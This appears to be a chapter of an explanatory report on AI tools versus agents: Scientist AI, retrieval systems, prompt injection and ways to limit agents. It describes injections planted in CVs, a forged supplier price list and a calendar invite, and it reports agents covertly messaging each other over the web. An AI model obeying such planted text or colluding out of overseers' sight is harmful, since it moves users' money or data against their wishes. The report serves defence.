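Even an accurate, well-meant answer can change the facts it describes. Gwern gives the example of Waze, a navigation app that doesn't control traffic lights or drive cars. So many people follow its directions that they change the traffic, and residents of Los Angeles and other places have accused such apps of making it worse.

This also creates a problem for anyone who trains a forecaster. Suppose the firm and many others ask the same system how likely a supplier is to go bankrupt this year. If the forecast is below 50%, customers stay, and the true chance is 30%. If it is 50% or more, they leave, and the true chance becomes 95%. Forecasts of 30% and 95% would both be right, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives, and the choice may decide whether the supplier survives.

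Now suppose the developers score each forecast after the event by its squared error, a standard measure. A forecast of 30% has an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and a forecast of 95% has one of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Training on these scores favours the forecast that ruins the supplier, because a near-certain bankruptcy is easier to predict than an uncertain one. This happens even though the developers asked only for accuracy, because they measured it after people had reacted to the forecast.

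LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the same incentive with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, and then throws the match. LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

In other cases no single forecast is right. Suppose the firm stocks up if the system forecasts at least a 50% chance of a parts shortage, and otherwise does nothing. Stocking up cuts the chance of a shortage to 10%, while doing nothing leaves it at 80%. Any single number is then wrong by at least 30 percentage points. The system can still answer correctly by giving the chance as 80% if the firm does nothing and 10% if it stocks up.

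### Will agents displace tools?

In an essay first published in 2016 and extended since, Gwern argues that tool systems will lose out to agents because agents are worth more to buyers and because they learn better, which means tools will also give worse answers. These two claims need different evidence, and one has held up better than the other.

The economic claim is based on bottlenecks. If an invoice takes ten minutes, five for the assistant and five for the clerk, even an infinitely fast assistant can only double the department's output, because the clerk still needs five minutes. The better the assistant gets, the more the firm gains by removing the clerk. Gwern also argues that human partners eventually add errors, citing chess played by teams of people and computers, where human mistakes increasingly decided games from about 2007.

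This prediction has mostly come true. Companies now sell agents that shop, write software and run for hours, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) observed that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on building general-purpose agents. Gwern did acknowledge that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change, and people still use systems that only answer questions.

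The economic argument is about which systems people will use, and a tool that loses customers is still as easy to control as before. The argument is a strong objection to any plan that relies on firms choosing tools voluntarily. It is a much weaker objection to a legal limit such as Aguirre's, though many countries would have to agree to such a limit for it to be enforceable.

Gwern's argument for the claim about learning starts with a short proof. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The two could still be equally good, so most of the essay gives examples of systems that improve by choosing which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which data to learn from, or which experiment to run next.

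The record since 2016 is mixed. Language models acquired most of their breadth by predicting words in a fixed body of text, without choosing any of it. AlphaFold, whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, learned to predict the shapes of proteins mainly from structures that scientists had already determined. But since 2024, developers have obtained large gains by letting models attempt problems and rewarding correct solutions. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model this way in 2025, its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%.

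The DeepSeek result supports Gwern's argument about training, but the finished model still only produced text. Most of Gwern's examples likewise don't give the finished system new ways to act. A network that chooses which words of a contract to concentrate on does not thereby widen the range of actions it can take. The claim about learning is a problem for tool systems only where a system must act on the world to learn, for example by running laboratory experiments or negotiating with real suppliers. The claim is plausible for those tasks, though a person can sometimes run the experiment instead, more slowly.

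### Scientist AI

The most detailed current proposal for a tool system is Scientist AI, which Bengio's team set out in 2025 and LawZero is now trying to build. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and no goals. In 2025, Bengio's team contrasted this design with building only narrow systems, a more obvious remedy that would give up the benefits of general intelligence. Bengio's team wants to train an oracle that never acquires aims, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors considered how to contain one that might have them.

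*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. It centres on a neural network called the Predictor, written *Q*, which takes a statement *y* and some context *x* and returns *Q(y | x)*, the probability that *y* is true given *x*. For the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for which word comes next.

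The training target is a Bayesian posterior, which is what a reasoner should believe after combining prior beliefs with evidence. Suppose 10% of new suppliers are unreliable, and that unreliable suppliers miss their first deadline 60% of the time and reliable ones 10% of the time. When a new supplier misses its first deadline, the probability that it is unreliable rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. The Predictor should approximate the result of this calculation for any statement in natural language:

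Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

P₀ is the prior, and Dₙ is the training data, which has *n* records. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it reports its estimate of Pₙ regardless of the report's effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data is limited or the prior is poor.

### Separating facts from claims

Most text records what somebody chose to write, which may be false or self-serving. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite the data before training the Predictor on it. They would enter direct measurements, program outputs and proven results as facts, and everything else as a record that a certain source made a certain statement at a certain time.

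A supplier might promise in a brochure to deliver within 48 hours. The rewritten record includes only the fact that the brochure made this promise in March, which is true even if the promise is false. The Predictor has to estimate whether the supplier really delivers that quickly from all the evidence, including delivery logs and other customers' complaints. Fornasiere and colleagues consider what would happen if someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. A model that imitates text would start to repeat them, whereas the Predictor should learn only that many people were making the claim.

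The rewriting also has a safety purpose. People write to persuade, deceive and protect themselves, and a model that learns to continue their text may pick up those habits. The Predictor is trained to explain such text and is not rewarded for producing more of it. Bengio and colleagues expect the rewriting to weaken prompt injection too, because it turns a command hidden in a document into a statement that someone wrote that command.

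A second component, the Explainer, proposes unstated facts that might account for the evidence, and the Predictor judges how likely each one is. For the missed deadline, the Explainer might propose a strike at the port, a cash shortage or a lost order. Misleading explanations do little harm because the Explainer doesn't determine their probabilities. When the evidence includes someone's claim, one of the explanations considered must be that the claim is true, so that the Predictor is trained to judge truth in fields where the data contain few established facts.

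All this depends on the rewriting working at scale. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but don't give a finished method. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, because it would already have learned from unlabelled text. LawZero would then have to train its Predictor from scratch, and training a leading model is extremely expensive.

### Training that never rewards consequences

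The bankruptcy example showed how a forecaster can come to favour outcomes that nobody wanted. Scientist AI addresses this with a rule that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. No part of training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers may use only tests on that data to choose between versions. Later events can enter the data for the next training run as ordinary observations.

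The Predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its own answers. Users or developers can ask it how likely the bankruptcy is if it announces a 30% chance, and again if it announces 95%, and it should answer both questions correctly. If several announcements would prove accurate, a separate program outside the network picks one by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the least harmful one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

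The rule applies to customers as well as developers. Suppose two forecasting products are for sale, and one happens to give 95% for the shaky suppliers. Its record will look better at the end of the year, so customers will buy it. They will have selected a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, even though no engineer broke the rule. LawZero can control its own training runs, but it would find it much harder to stop customers from choosing products this way.

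Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. If any swap of possible futures leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities, a consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same answer to a question and to its swapped version. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and announcing a higher probability of "up" makes "up" more likely. The swap in this case exchanges up and down.

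Suppose a Predictor tried to steer the number to +5. At +3 it would announce a high probability of "up". The mirror rule would then require it to announce a high probability of "down" at −3, which would push the number further from +5. It therefore can't steer to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

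Real outcomes rarely come in such pairs. For example, a supplier's survival and its bankruptcy have different causes and prior probabilities, so they can't simply be swapped. Bengio and colleagues note that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they do not analyse, and that outsiders could hardly test for the property by observing a Predictor's answers. The protection therefore depends mostly on the plain rule about training signals, and an auditor who could read the training code could largely check whether that rule was followed.

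### Withholding dangerous answers

A Predictor with no goals would answer a poisoner's questions as readily as a doctor's. Bengio and colleagues therefore put a guardrail between the Predictor and the user. The designers first specify a harmful event *H*. For each question, the system estimates the probability of *H* if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would increase that probability by at least a threshold α.

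LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to one of the listed harms, so the system returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

The system measures the increase in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(p / (1 − p)). If answering raised the chance of harm from 5% to 30%, it would multiply the odds by about eight and add 2.1 to the log-odds.

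Under this measure, the guardrail can block an answer that adds less risk than one it releases. If α is 0.7, which corresponds to roughly doubling the odds of harm, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 3% but release one that raised it from 50% to 60%, although the second adds five times as much risk. Designers who care about the number of people harmed would need an additional limit.

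Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 answers each add 0.1 to the log-odds of harm, each one passes, but together they raise the chance of harm from 1% to over 99% if their effects simply add up. Bengio and colleagues recognise this and say that anyone deploying the system must separately show that the total risk over a whole period of use stays acceptable. They also assume that silence is the safe choice, which it may not be when a doctor needs an answer at once.

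### What the 2026 theorem bounds

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that underestimated harm in critical cases could cause the guardrail to miss a disaster. The main theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the probability that training produces such a Predictor.

The theorem counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a set amount, compared with never answering anything. It judges this by the ideal posterior Pₙ. At every step of training:

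probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose we take all the Predictors that random starting settings could produce and group them by their overall distance from Pₙ. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a group. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the theorem only shows that the probability is at most 1, which is true of any probability.

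The proof takes a few lines. Within each group, the dangerous share during training is at most *C* × *R*, so the average across groups is too. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem is simple algebra once its main assumption is granted. It is harder to show that *C* and *R* are both small, and nobody can yet calculate either.

They argue that *R* is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot, where severe harm to 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 risky moments for each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They caution that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

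The warning deserves more emphasis than the number. A single misconception could cause all 10,000 errors, for example if the Predictor took every joke about despair as a sign of good spirits. If 1% of Predictors shared that misconception, close to 1% of Predictors could be dangerous. The more detailed version of the theorem allows for this, and Bengio and colleagues concede that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if harmful errors coincide with common mistakes.

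They argue that *C* is small because training contains no signal pointing towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is a reasonable argument against hidden scheming but a weaker one against shared misconceptions, which training can produce without such a signal. *C* also depends on how real networks learn, which experiments could investigate.

The case as a whole also requires that nobody chose the prior or the data to steer the result, and that the guarded system is safe when its answers come from Pₙ itself. A simpler result in the same paper doesn't need the assumption about *C*. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches Pₙ and so becomes as safe as Pₙ would be. But this result covers only the limit, which no real Predictor will reach.

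### Honest error, misuse and agents

LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions and covers one specific risk, that the Predictor could develop hidden goals.

The theorem does not rule out honest errors. Suppose criminals invent a new kind of invoice fraud that has left no trace in the data. Pₙ will assign it a low probability, and a Predictor that matches Pₙ perfectly will label a fraudulent payment safe. The firm will lose money even though the theorem counts the system as safe. In a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio said that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. Even if he is right, its mistakes can still harm users.

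One way to allow for such mistakes is to be deliberately pessimistic. An abstract on researcher Pietro Greiner's page at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, describes a method that searches for cautious but plausible hypotheses and bounds the risk of harm under them. If one plausible explanation of a payment is fraud, a guardrail can act on that explanation even when the risk averaged over all explanations is low. This helps only if the true explanation is among those considered.

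The theorem also doesn't cover misuse. A more accurate Predictor gives better help to someone who wants to make a toxin, so LawZero's statement in its announcement that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety holds only for danger that arises within the Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access will need restrictions, and suggest that a public version might answer only factual questions and refuse questions about what agents would do. That would block requests to predict an expert chemist's next step, but it would also stop the purchasing department from asking whether a supplier is likely to raise its prices, since suppliers are agents too.

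The most important gap for control is that a Predictor can be used inside an agent. The firm could write a short script that lists ten possible orders, asks the Predictor how likely each is to cut yearly costs, and places the most likely one. The Predictor has no goals or bank access, but the script supplies both. Replacing the second step in this way turns Karnofsky's tool into his agent. Bengio and colleagues say that a system built around the Predictor may be agentic even though the Predictor is not, and they leave the safety of such systems to future work.

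In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Raymond D makes a similar criticism of the 2025 proposal's definitions. A network that rates the quality of chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays its top-rated move, even though the network itself has not changed. We therefore learn little about what a system will do in use by calling it a mere predictor.

The criticism is right about deployment, and it supports the view that control depends on what people connect a model to, but it doesn't refute the argument about training. Two classifiers may look the same from outside even though developers trained one to match fixed evidence and the other on what happened after people followed its advice. Only the second kind of training creates any pressure to slant answers. A firm building an agent would still do better to use the first classifier, because it could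 then read the agent's goal in the script and change it.

### Experiments and outside criticism

The 2026 paper reports no experiments but proposes some, including a search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar overall error. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the search could miss them, so finding none would not prove it. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no test of a trained Predictor either, though the list is incomplete. The one experiment it described found that existing language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy.

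Outside criticism so far comes mostly from forum posts and comments. The LessWrong post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises two main concerns. The first is that the plan does not adequately address what would follow if it succeeded, and so would run into the same alignment failures as agents. The second is that the training method would fall short in both theory and practice. The first concern has some merit, because it takes little code to turn a good predictor into an agent. Nobody can settle the second without building a Predictor and measuring it.

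*AI Safety* (2026) combines the Predictor with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system. In its example, an agent proposes to install a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the patch's effects. Another component has to be able to block the installation, just as Gu and Zhu's layer has to stand between an agent and its tools.

LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. This is a sensible response to Gwern's economic argument, because it doesn't require anyone to give up agents. But the Predictor would then first be used to judge actions proposed by agents, which may try many versions of a harmful plan until the Predictor wrongly approves one.

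## What changes when a system reads outside documents?

A purchasing assistant that answers only from its training is of limited use, because that training didn't include the firm's contracts. The firm therefore connects it to a folder of supplier contracts, price lists, old invoices and e-mails. The assistant still only answers questions, and a clerk still makes every payment, but people outside the firm now write some of the text that reaches the model.

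### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave this kind of system its usual name, often shortened to RAG. Suppose a clerk asks how long a supplier called Northgate guarantees its valves. The system then goes through four steps:

1. Query: the system turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for every passage in the supplier files.
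2. Search: a program compares the question's vector with each passage's vector and gives the passage a score.
3. Selection: the program copies the few highest-scoring passages into the model's prompt, next to the question.
4. Answer: the model writes a reply based on everything in the prompt.

A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but if they had only two, the question might be (0.8, 0.6) and a passage about guarantees might be (0.6, 0.8), which gives a score of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage about parking might be (0.6, −0.8), which would score 0. Lewis and colleagues searched 21 million Wikipedia passages this way and used five or ten for each question.

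The score measures how closely a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true, so a forged guarantee can score as high as the real one.

### Files that people can correct, withdraw and restrict

Retrieval gives the firm a new way to control the answers, because people can read and edit the files the system uses. Lewis and colleagues tested this by swapping their system's copy of Wikipedia, without retraining the model, and asking who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018. With a 2016 copy, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the year didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% or less.

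A fact that a model absorbed in training is much harder to correct than one it reads from an outside document. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) notes that developers have to retrain or rebuild a network's memory to revise knowledge compressed into its parameters. If a system that uses retrieval gives a clerk the wrong guarantee period, the clerk can look at the passages behind the answer, find that one comes from an expired contract, and delete it. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, argue for retrieval largely for these reasons.

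This control is incomplete because the model keeps what it learned in training. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This helps when the firm wants accuracy, but deleting a file doesn't remove the same information from the model. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that models often write statements that the retrieved text doesn't support. A list of sources therefore shows what the model received, which may differ from what it relied on.

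The firm can also restrict files by user, since the search program can skip any file the user isn't allowed to open. A trained model has no such filter, so *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes giving people access to a model trained on restricted documents only if they may read all of those documents.

The same paper warns that retrieval has to respect the permissions of everyone in a conversation. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to draft an e-mail to Northgate. If the assistant searches everything the clerk may read, a rival's confidential quote could end up in the draft. Limiting the search to files that Northgate may also read would prevent this but leave the assistant with few files to work from.

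Even a correct filter can leak, because a model may infer hidden information from what it is free to use (*Permit*, 2026). For example, if the clerk may see the total spent on valves and the shares of four of the five suppliers, the assistant can work out the fifth supplier's share by subtraction.

### Instructions and data in the same text

Permissions of this kind control who may read a file, but it also matters who may write one. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that a non-confidential document may contain instructions an attacker has planted, and that checking the user's identity before the search does not stop those instructions.

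In a prompt injection attack, text in the material a model reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. An attacker can type the text into the system directly or leave it in a document that the system later retrieves. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of the second method in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview.

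The title refers to an older problem with databases, which take commands in a language called SQL. Attackers used to type SQL commands into web forms, and careless programs passed them on to the database. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never executes the text. David C argues that current language models may never have an equivalent solution. A model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, regardless of who wrote each part.

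Developers can mark outside text as data, train models to give it less authority, or screen it for suspicious phrases. David C accepts that some of these techniques make attacks harder but warns against any product that claims to stop attacks entirely. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes markers and warnings as useful but not a hard security boundary.

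*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of attacks is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space with no enforced separation. The theorem gives no success rate for attacks, and is equally consistent with a model that resists 9,999 attempts out of 10,000 and one that resists none. It also leaves open whether a different architecture could do better. For the firm, the result is a reason not to rely on the model as the only defence.

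Purchasing poses another difficulty because suppliers' documents contain many legitimate requests, such as payments due on invoices and deadlines in contracts. The firm wants its assistant to consider "pay within 30 days" and ignore "pay today, to this new account", though both may come from the same supplier. Even if every sentence were correctly labeled with its author, the assistant would still have to decide which of the supplier's requests to grant.

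### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program in this position is called a confused deputy, which means it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also had permission to update the company's billing file, because it recorded how much computer time people used. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging information, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system had checked the compiler's permission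 when it should have checked the user's.

A compiler is fairly simple to fix: it can use the user's permissions for files that the user names and its own for the billing file. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it has no similar fix. Everything in the prompt can influence every word of the reply, so nobody can reliably tell whether a payment request came from the clerk's question or from a sentence in Northgate's price list.

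Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe prompt injection as a form of this problem in which untrusted text gets an agent to act with the user's authority. They conclude that valid credentials are not enough, and that the system should establish that the right person authorised each specific tool use.

### One sentence, two outcomes

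Suppose a fraudster sends the firm a fake price list in Northgate's name. The list includes an instruction for the assistant to treat a certain bank account as Northgate's verified account and to settle the open invoice today. A clerk then asks what the firm owes Northgate, and the search selects the passage containing that instruction.

If the assistant can only read, the worst immediate result is a wrong answer. The clerk sees the fraudster's account number, but no money has moved. The clerk may still trust the answer and pay the fraudster, but the firm has a chance to catch the error first.

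If the assistant can also make payments, the same sentence can lead the same model to send the money. The clerk asked only for a figure and may not learn of the payment until the next bank statement. The request looks valid to the bank because it comes from the firm's own assistant. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but the outcomes differ because the second system can take more kinds of action.

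Suppose one fraudulent document in 100 misleads the model, and clerks notice nine out of ten of the resulting wrong answers. The read-only system then leads to a wrong payment for one fraudulent document in 1,000, compared with one in 100 for the agent that makes payments itself. The gap narrows if the clerks stop checking.

David C suggests planning for the worst thing an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. This test is useful because it doesn't require estimating how easily the model can be fooled. If the firm would never give a stranger the password to its bank account, it shouldn't let an assistant that reads strangers' documents use that account freely. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule, that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible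 for that text to trigger a consequential action. The paper also describes several designs that implement this rule.

### When the documents are simply wrong

A document can mislead a model without containing any instruction. For example, a price list may be outdated or forged. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent this, because the model would still be using the false prices as data, as its developers intended.

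Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, measured how much damage false documents do. They gave five models 700 multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. For each question, the document collection held one correct reference article and twelve altered versions, and a filter determined which versions the search could find. The table shows the share of questions that three of the models answered correctly. The last column is an average over subtle, moderate and obvious alterations.

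| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Documents with a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the two smaller models did little better than that when given false documents. Qwen scored higher than Opus without documents but far worse with false ones. A firm therefore can't judge how well a model will resist false documents from its score without documents, or from a test with accurate ones, where all five models scored at least 98.6%.

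Mixed collections did less harm. When the search covered all versions at once, about 79% of the retrieved passages were altered, yet Opus still answered 95.0% of questions correctly and Llama 74.7%. Yang and colleagues warn that their figures are meant for comparing models and types of error, not for predicting failure rates in real use. They built the documents from the test questions and didn't prompt the models to look for inconsistencies.

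Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with more realistic material in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They gave six models health questions, each with a single document. On 27 neutrally worded general health questions, GPT-5 was right 81.6% of the time without a document and 98.7% with a helpful one. A misleading document written by a person lowered its accuracy to 43.4%, and the most effective kind of AI-written misinformation lowered it to 2.6%. The models did better on questions about COVID-19, perhaps because developers had trained them more carefully on that subject.

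Good evidence helped offset bad evidence. In a further test with GPT-4.1, worded to favour the right answer, accuracy with the worst documents was 1.7%. Adding one helpful document raised it to between 39% and 45%, depending on the order of the documents. When eight of ten passages were helpful, the model was nearly always right. This is a reason for the firm to keep several independent records of an important fact, such as a supplier's account number. They help only if the search finds them, however, and a fraudster who can add many files to the folder may crowd them out.

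The firm might instead tell the assistant to answer only from its files. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested that instruction on a small version of Llama, using 37 questions about well-known facts. Given three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% correctly when it had no passages and could use its own knowledge. The evidence is limited to one small model, but it illustrates a trade-off, because an assistant that keeps more strictly to the firm's files also depends more on whoever can write to those files.

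### Is reading harmless?

A search doesn't change a supplier record or move any money, so read access is fairly safe when the assistant searches a closed folder that only the firm's own staff can write to. It is much less safe with an e-mail inbox or the web, where strangers can write what the assistant will read. If the assistant saves what it has read, a false passage can affect later sessions too.

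Reading can also send information out. When the assistant searches the web for news of Northgate's insolvency, the search company can see that somebody at the firm is worried about Northgate. If injected text influences what the assistant looks up, the assistant's requests may reveal confidential details from other files. A firm can reduce this risk by not giving the same assistant access to both private files and the open web, though the assistant then can't compare a supplier's quote with current market prices.

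In September 2026, researchers with the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents on a web-retrieval task had used the public web to communicate with one another, though they were only supposed to read it (*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, collusion.wiki). A firm that calls its assistant "read-only" should therefore check what the assistant's connections allow it to send.

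## Can an agent's actions be limited even if its model fails?

The purchasing assistant becomes an agent when the firm lets it pay invoices on its own. Its model may misread a contract, follow a prompt injection in a supplier's document, or make a bad decision. The firm wants limits that hold in all of these cases. Security engineers have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, because companies have long had to run programs they could not fully trust.

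### Least privilege and confinement

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which matter most here. *Least privilege* means every program and user should have only the permissions their job requires. *Complete mediation* means the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. The online guide *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* calls complete mediation the core of access control today.

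Under least privilege, the assistant may pay suppliers on the vetted list but may not edit the list. Complete mediation means that every payment goes through the payment software. Gu and Zhu's layer also depends on complete mediation.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program, because the agent chooses how to do the job. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares two plans for writing a report. One processes approved records on the company's own computers, while the other retrieves a larger dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the second plan may seem necessary to someone who sees only that plan, even though the report could be written without them. Zhou and Zhang propose that the agent first look for an adequate plan within its existing permissions, and ask for more only if it finds none.

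Permissions also do little to limit what a program does with data it has legitimately received. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file or send it in a message. It could also hide the data in its bill, which the owner has to see. If the bill can be any amount from €10.00 to €19.99, it has 1,000 possible values and can carry about 10 bits of the customer's data.

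Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the program keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program. He rejected this as impractical. His alternative allowed the program to call other programs if they were also confined or if the customer trusted them. The customer would determine what went into legitimate channels like the bill, for example by calculating the charge from published prices. Other channels are harder to close. A program can signal to an outsider by slowing down or speeding up the whole computer, and Lampson suggested that a customer might settle for limiting how much information gets out this way.

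Lampson noted that confinement is a constraint somebody imposes on a program while it runs, not a property of the program. The same is true of a language model. But a fully isolated agent could not pay anyone, so the firm has to decide which calls to allow and under what conditions.

### Making failure rarer or limiting its effects

Some defences, such as extra training or a second model that screens documents, make an agent's model less likely to misbehave. Others, such as the payment software's check against the vetted list, limit what happens when it does.

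The important difference between defences is whether they depend on a model's judgement. A screening model is separate from the agent, but an attacker can fool it too. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls such defences probabilistic and cites research in which attackers overcame more than a dozen of them.

Models have become much better at resisting known attacks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested four recent models on 105 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated office work. All four resisted every attack without any outside limits. The paper also notes that OpenAI's automated attack-testing system consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5, so success against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence about new ones.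 Better training still helps because it prevents many failures that an outside limit would otherwise have to catch.

### Six restricted designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a rule that text from an untrusted source must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs for useful agents that follow this rule, each of which gives up some flexibility.

| Design | What it forbids | What it still permits |
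|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Feeding the results of actions back to the model | Choosing from a fixed list of actions, some with blanks to fill in |
| Plan-then-execute | Adding or changing steps after reading outside text | Using outside text to fill in the details of planned steps |
| Map-reduce | Letting one document affect how the agent treats another | Reading each document separately and returning a restricted answer, such as yes or no |
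| Dual LLM | Giving tools to the model that reads untrusted text | Letting a second model, which has tools, pass that text along without seeing it |
| Code-then-execute | Rewriting the program once it is running on outside data | Running a program that calls tools, and models without tools, in a set way |
| Context minimisation | Letting the user's wording influence the final reply | Turning the request into a query and replying from the result |

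In an action selector, the model chooses from a fixed set of actions but doesn't see the results. For example, when a clerk asks where an order is, the model chooses "look up order status", and ordinary software shows the result to the clerk. An instruction hidden in the order record therefore never reaches the model. However, this also means the model can't read the status and decide to contact the supplier about a delay.

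Map-reduce suits jobs with many documents. In one example, an agent must find this month's invoices and e-mail them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can send a malicious file that the model marks as an invoice, but they could have got the same result by sending a real invoice.

In the dual-LLM design, a model without tools might extract an e-mail address from a supplier's letter. Ordinary software stores the address under a name such as "VAR1". The model with tools can then have the software send an e-mail to VAR1, but it never receives the address itself.

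Context minimisation addresses attacks in the user's prompt, whether the user wrote them or pasted them in by accident. For example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to talk it into a large discount. The system converts the request into a database search and deletes the customer's wording before the model writes the reply.

### Sending the schedule

Plan-then-execute is the easiest design to follow in detail. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The assistant makes a plan before it opens the calendar:

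1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an e-mail to John Doe, with text to follow.

Suppose an outsider has sent the user an invitation for 3 p.m. whose description tells the assistant to forward the user's inbox to another address. The attack fails because the plan has no step that forwards the inbox, and its only recipient is John Doe.

The description can still affect the text of the e-mail. It might make the assistant leave out the 11 a.m. meeting or add a request for John Doe to approve a transfer. John Doe has good reason to believe such a request, since it comes from an employee's own account. The code-then-execute version has the same weakness because its program uses a model without tools to format the schedule, and the invitation can mislead that model.

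The recipient is safe only because the user named him. If the user had told the assistant to reply to whoever asked for the schedule, the address would have come from an e-mail that an attacker could have written. A fixed list of steps can also allow more than it appears to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that has committed to using only commands for finding and moving files. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

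### Information-flow control

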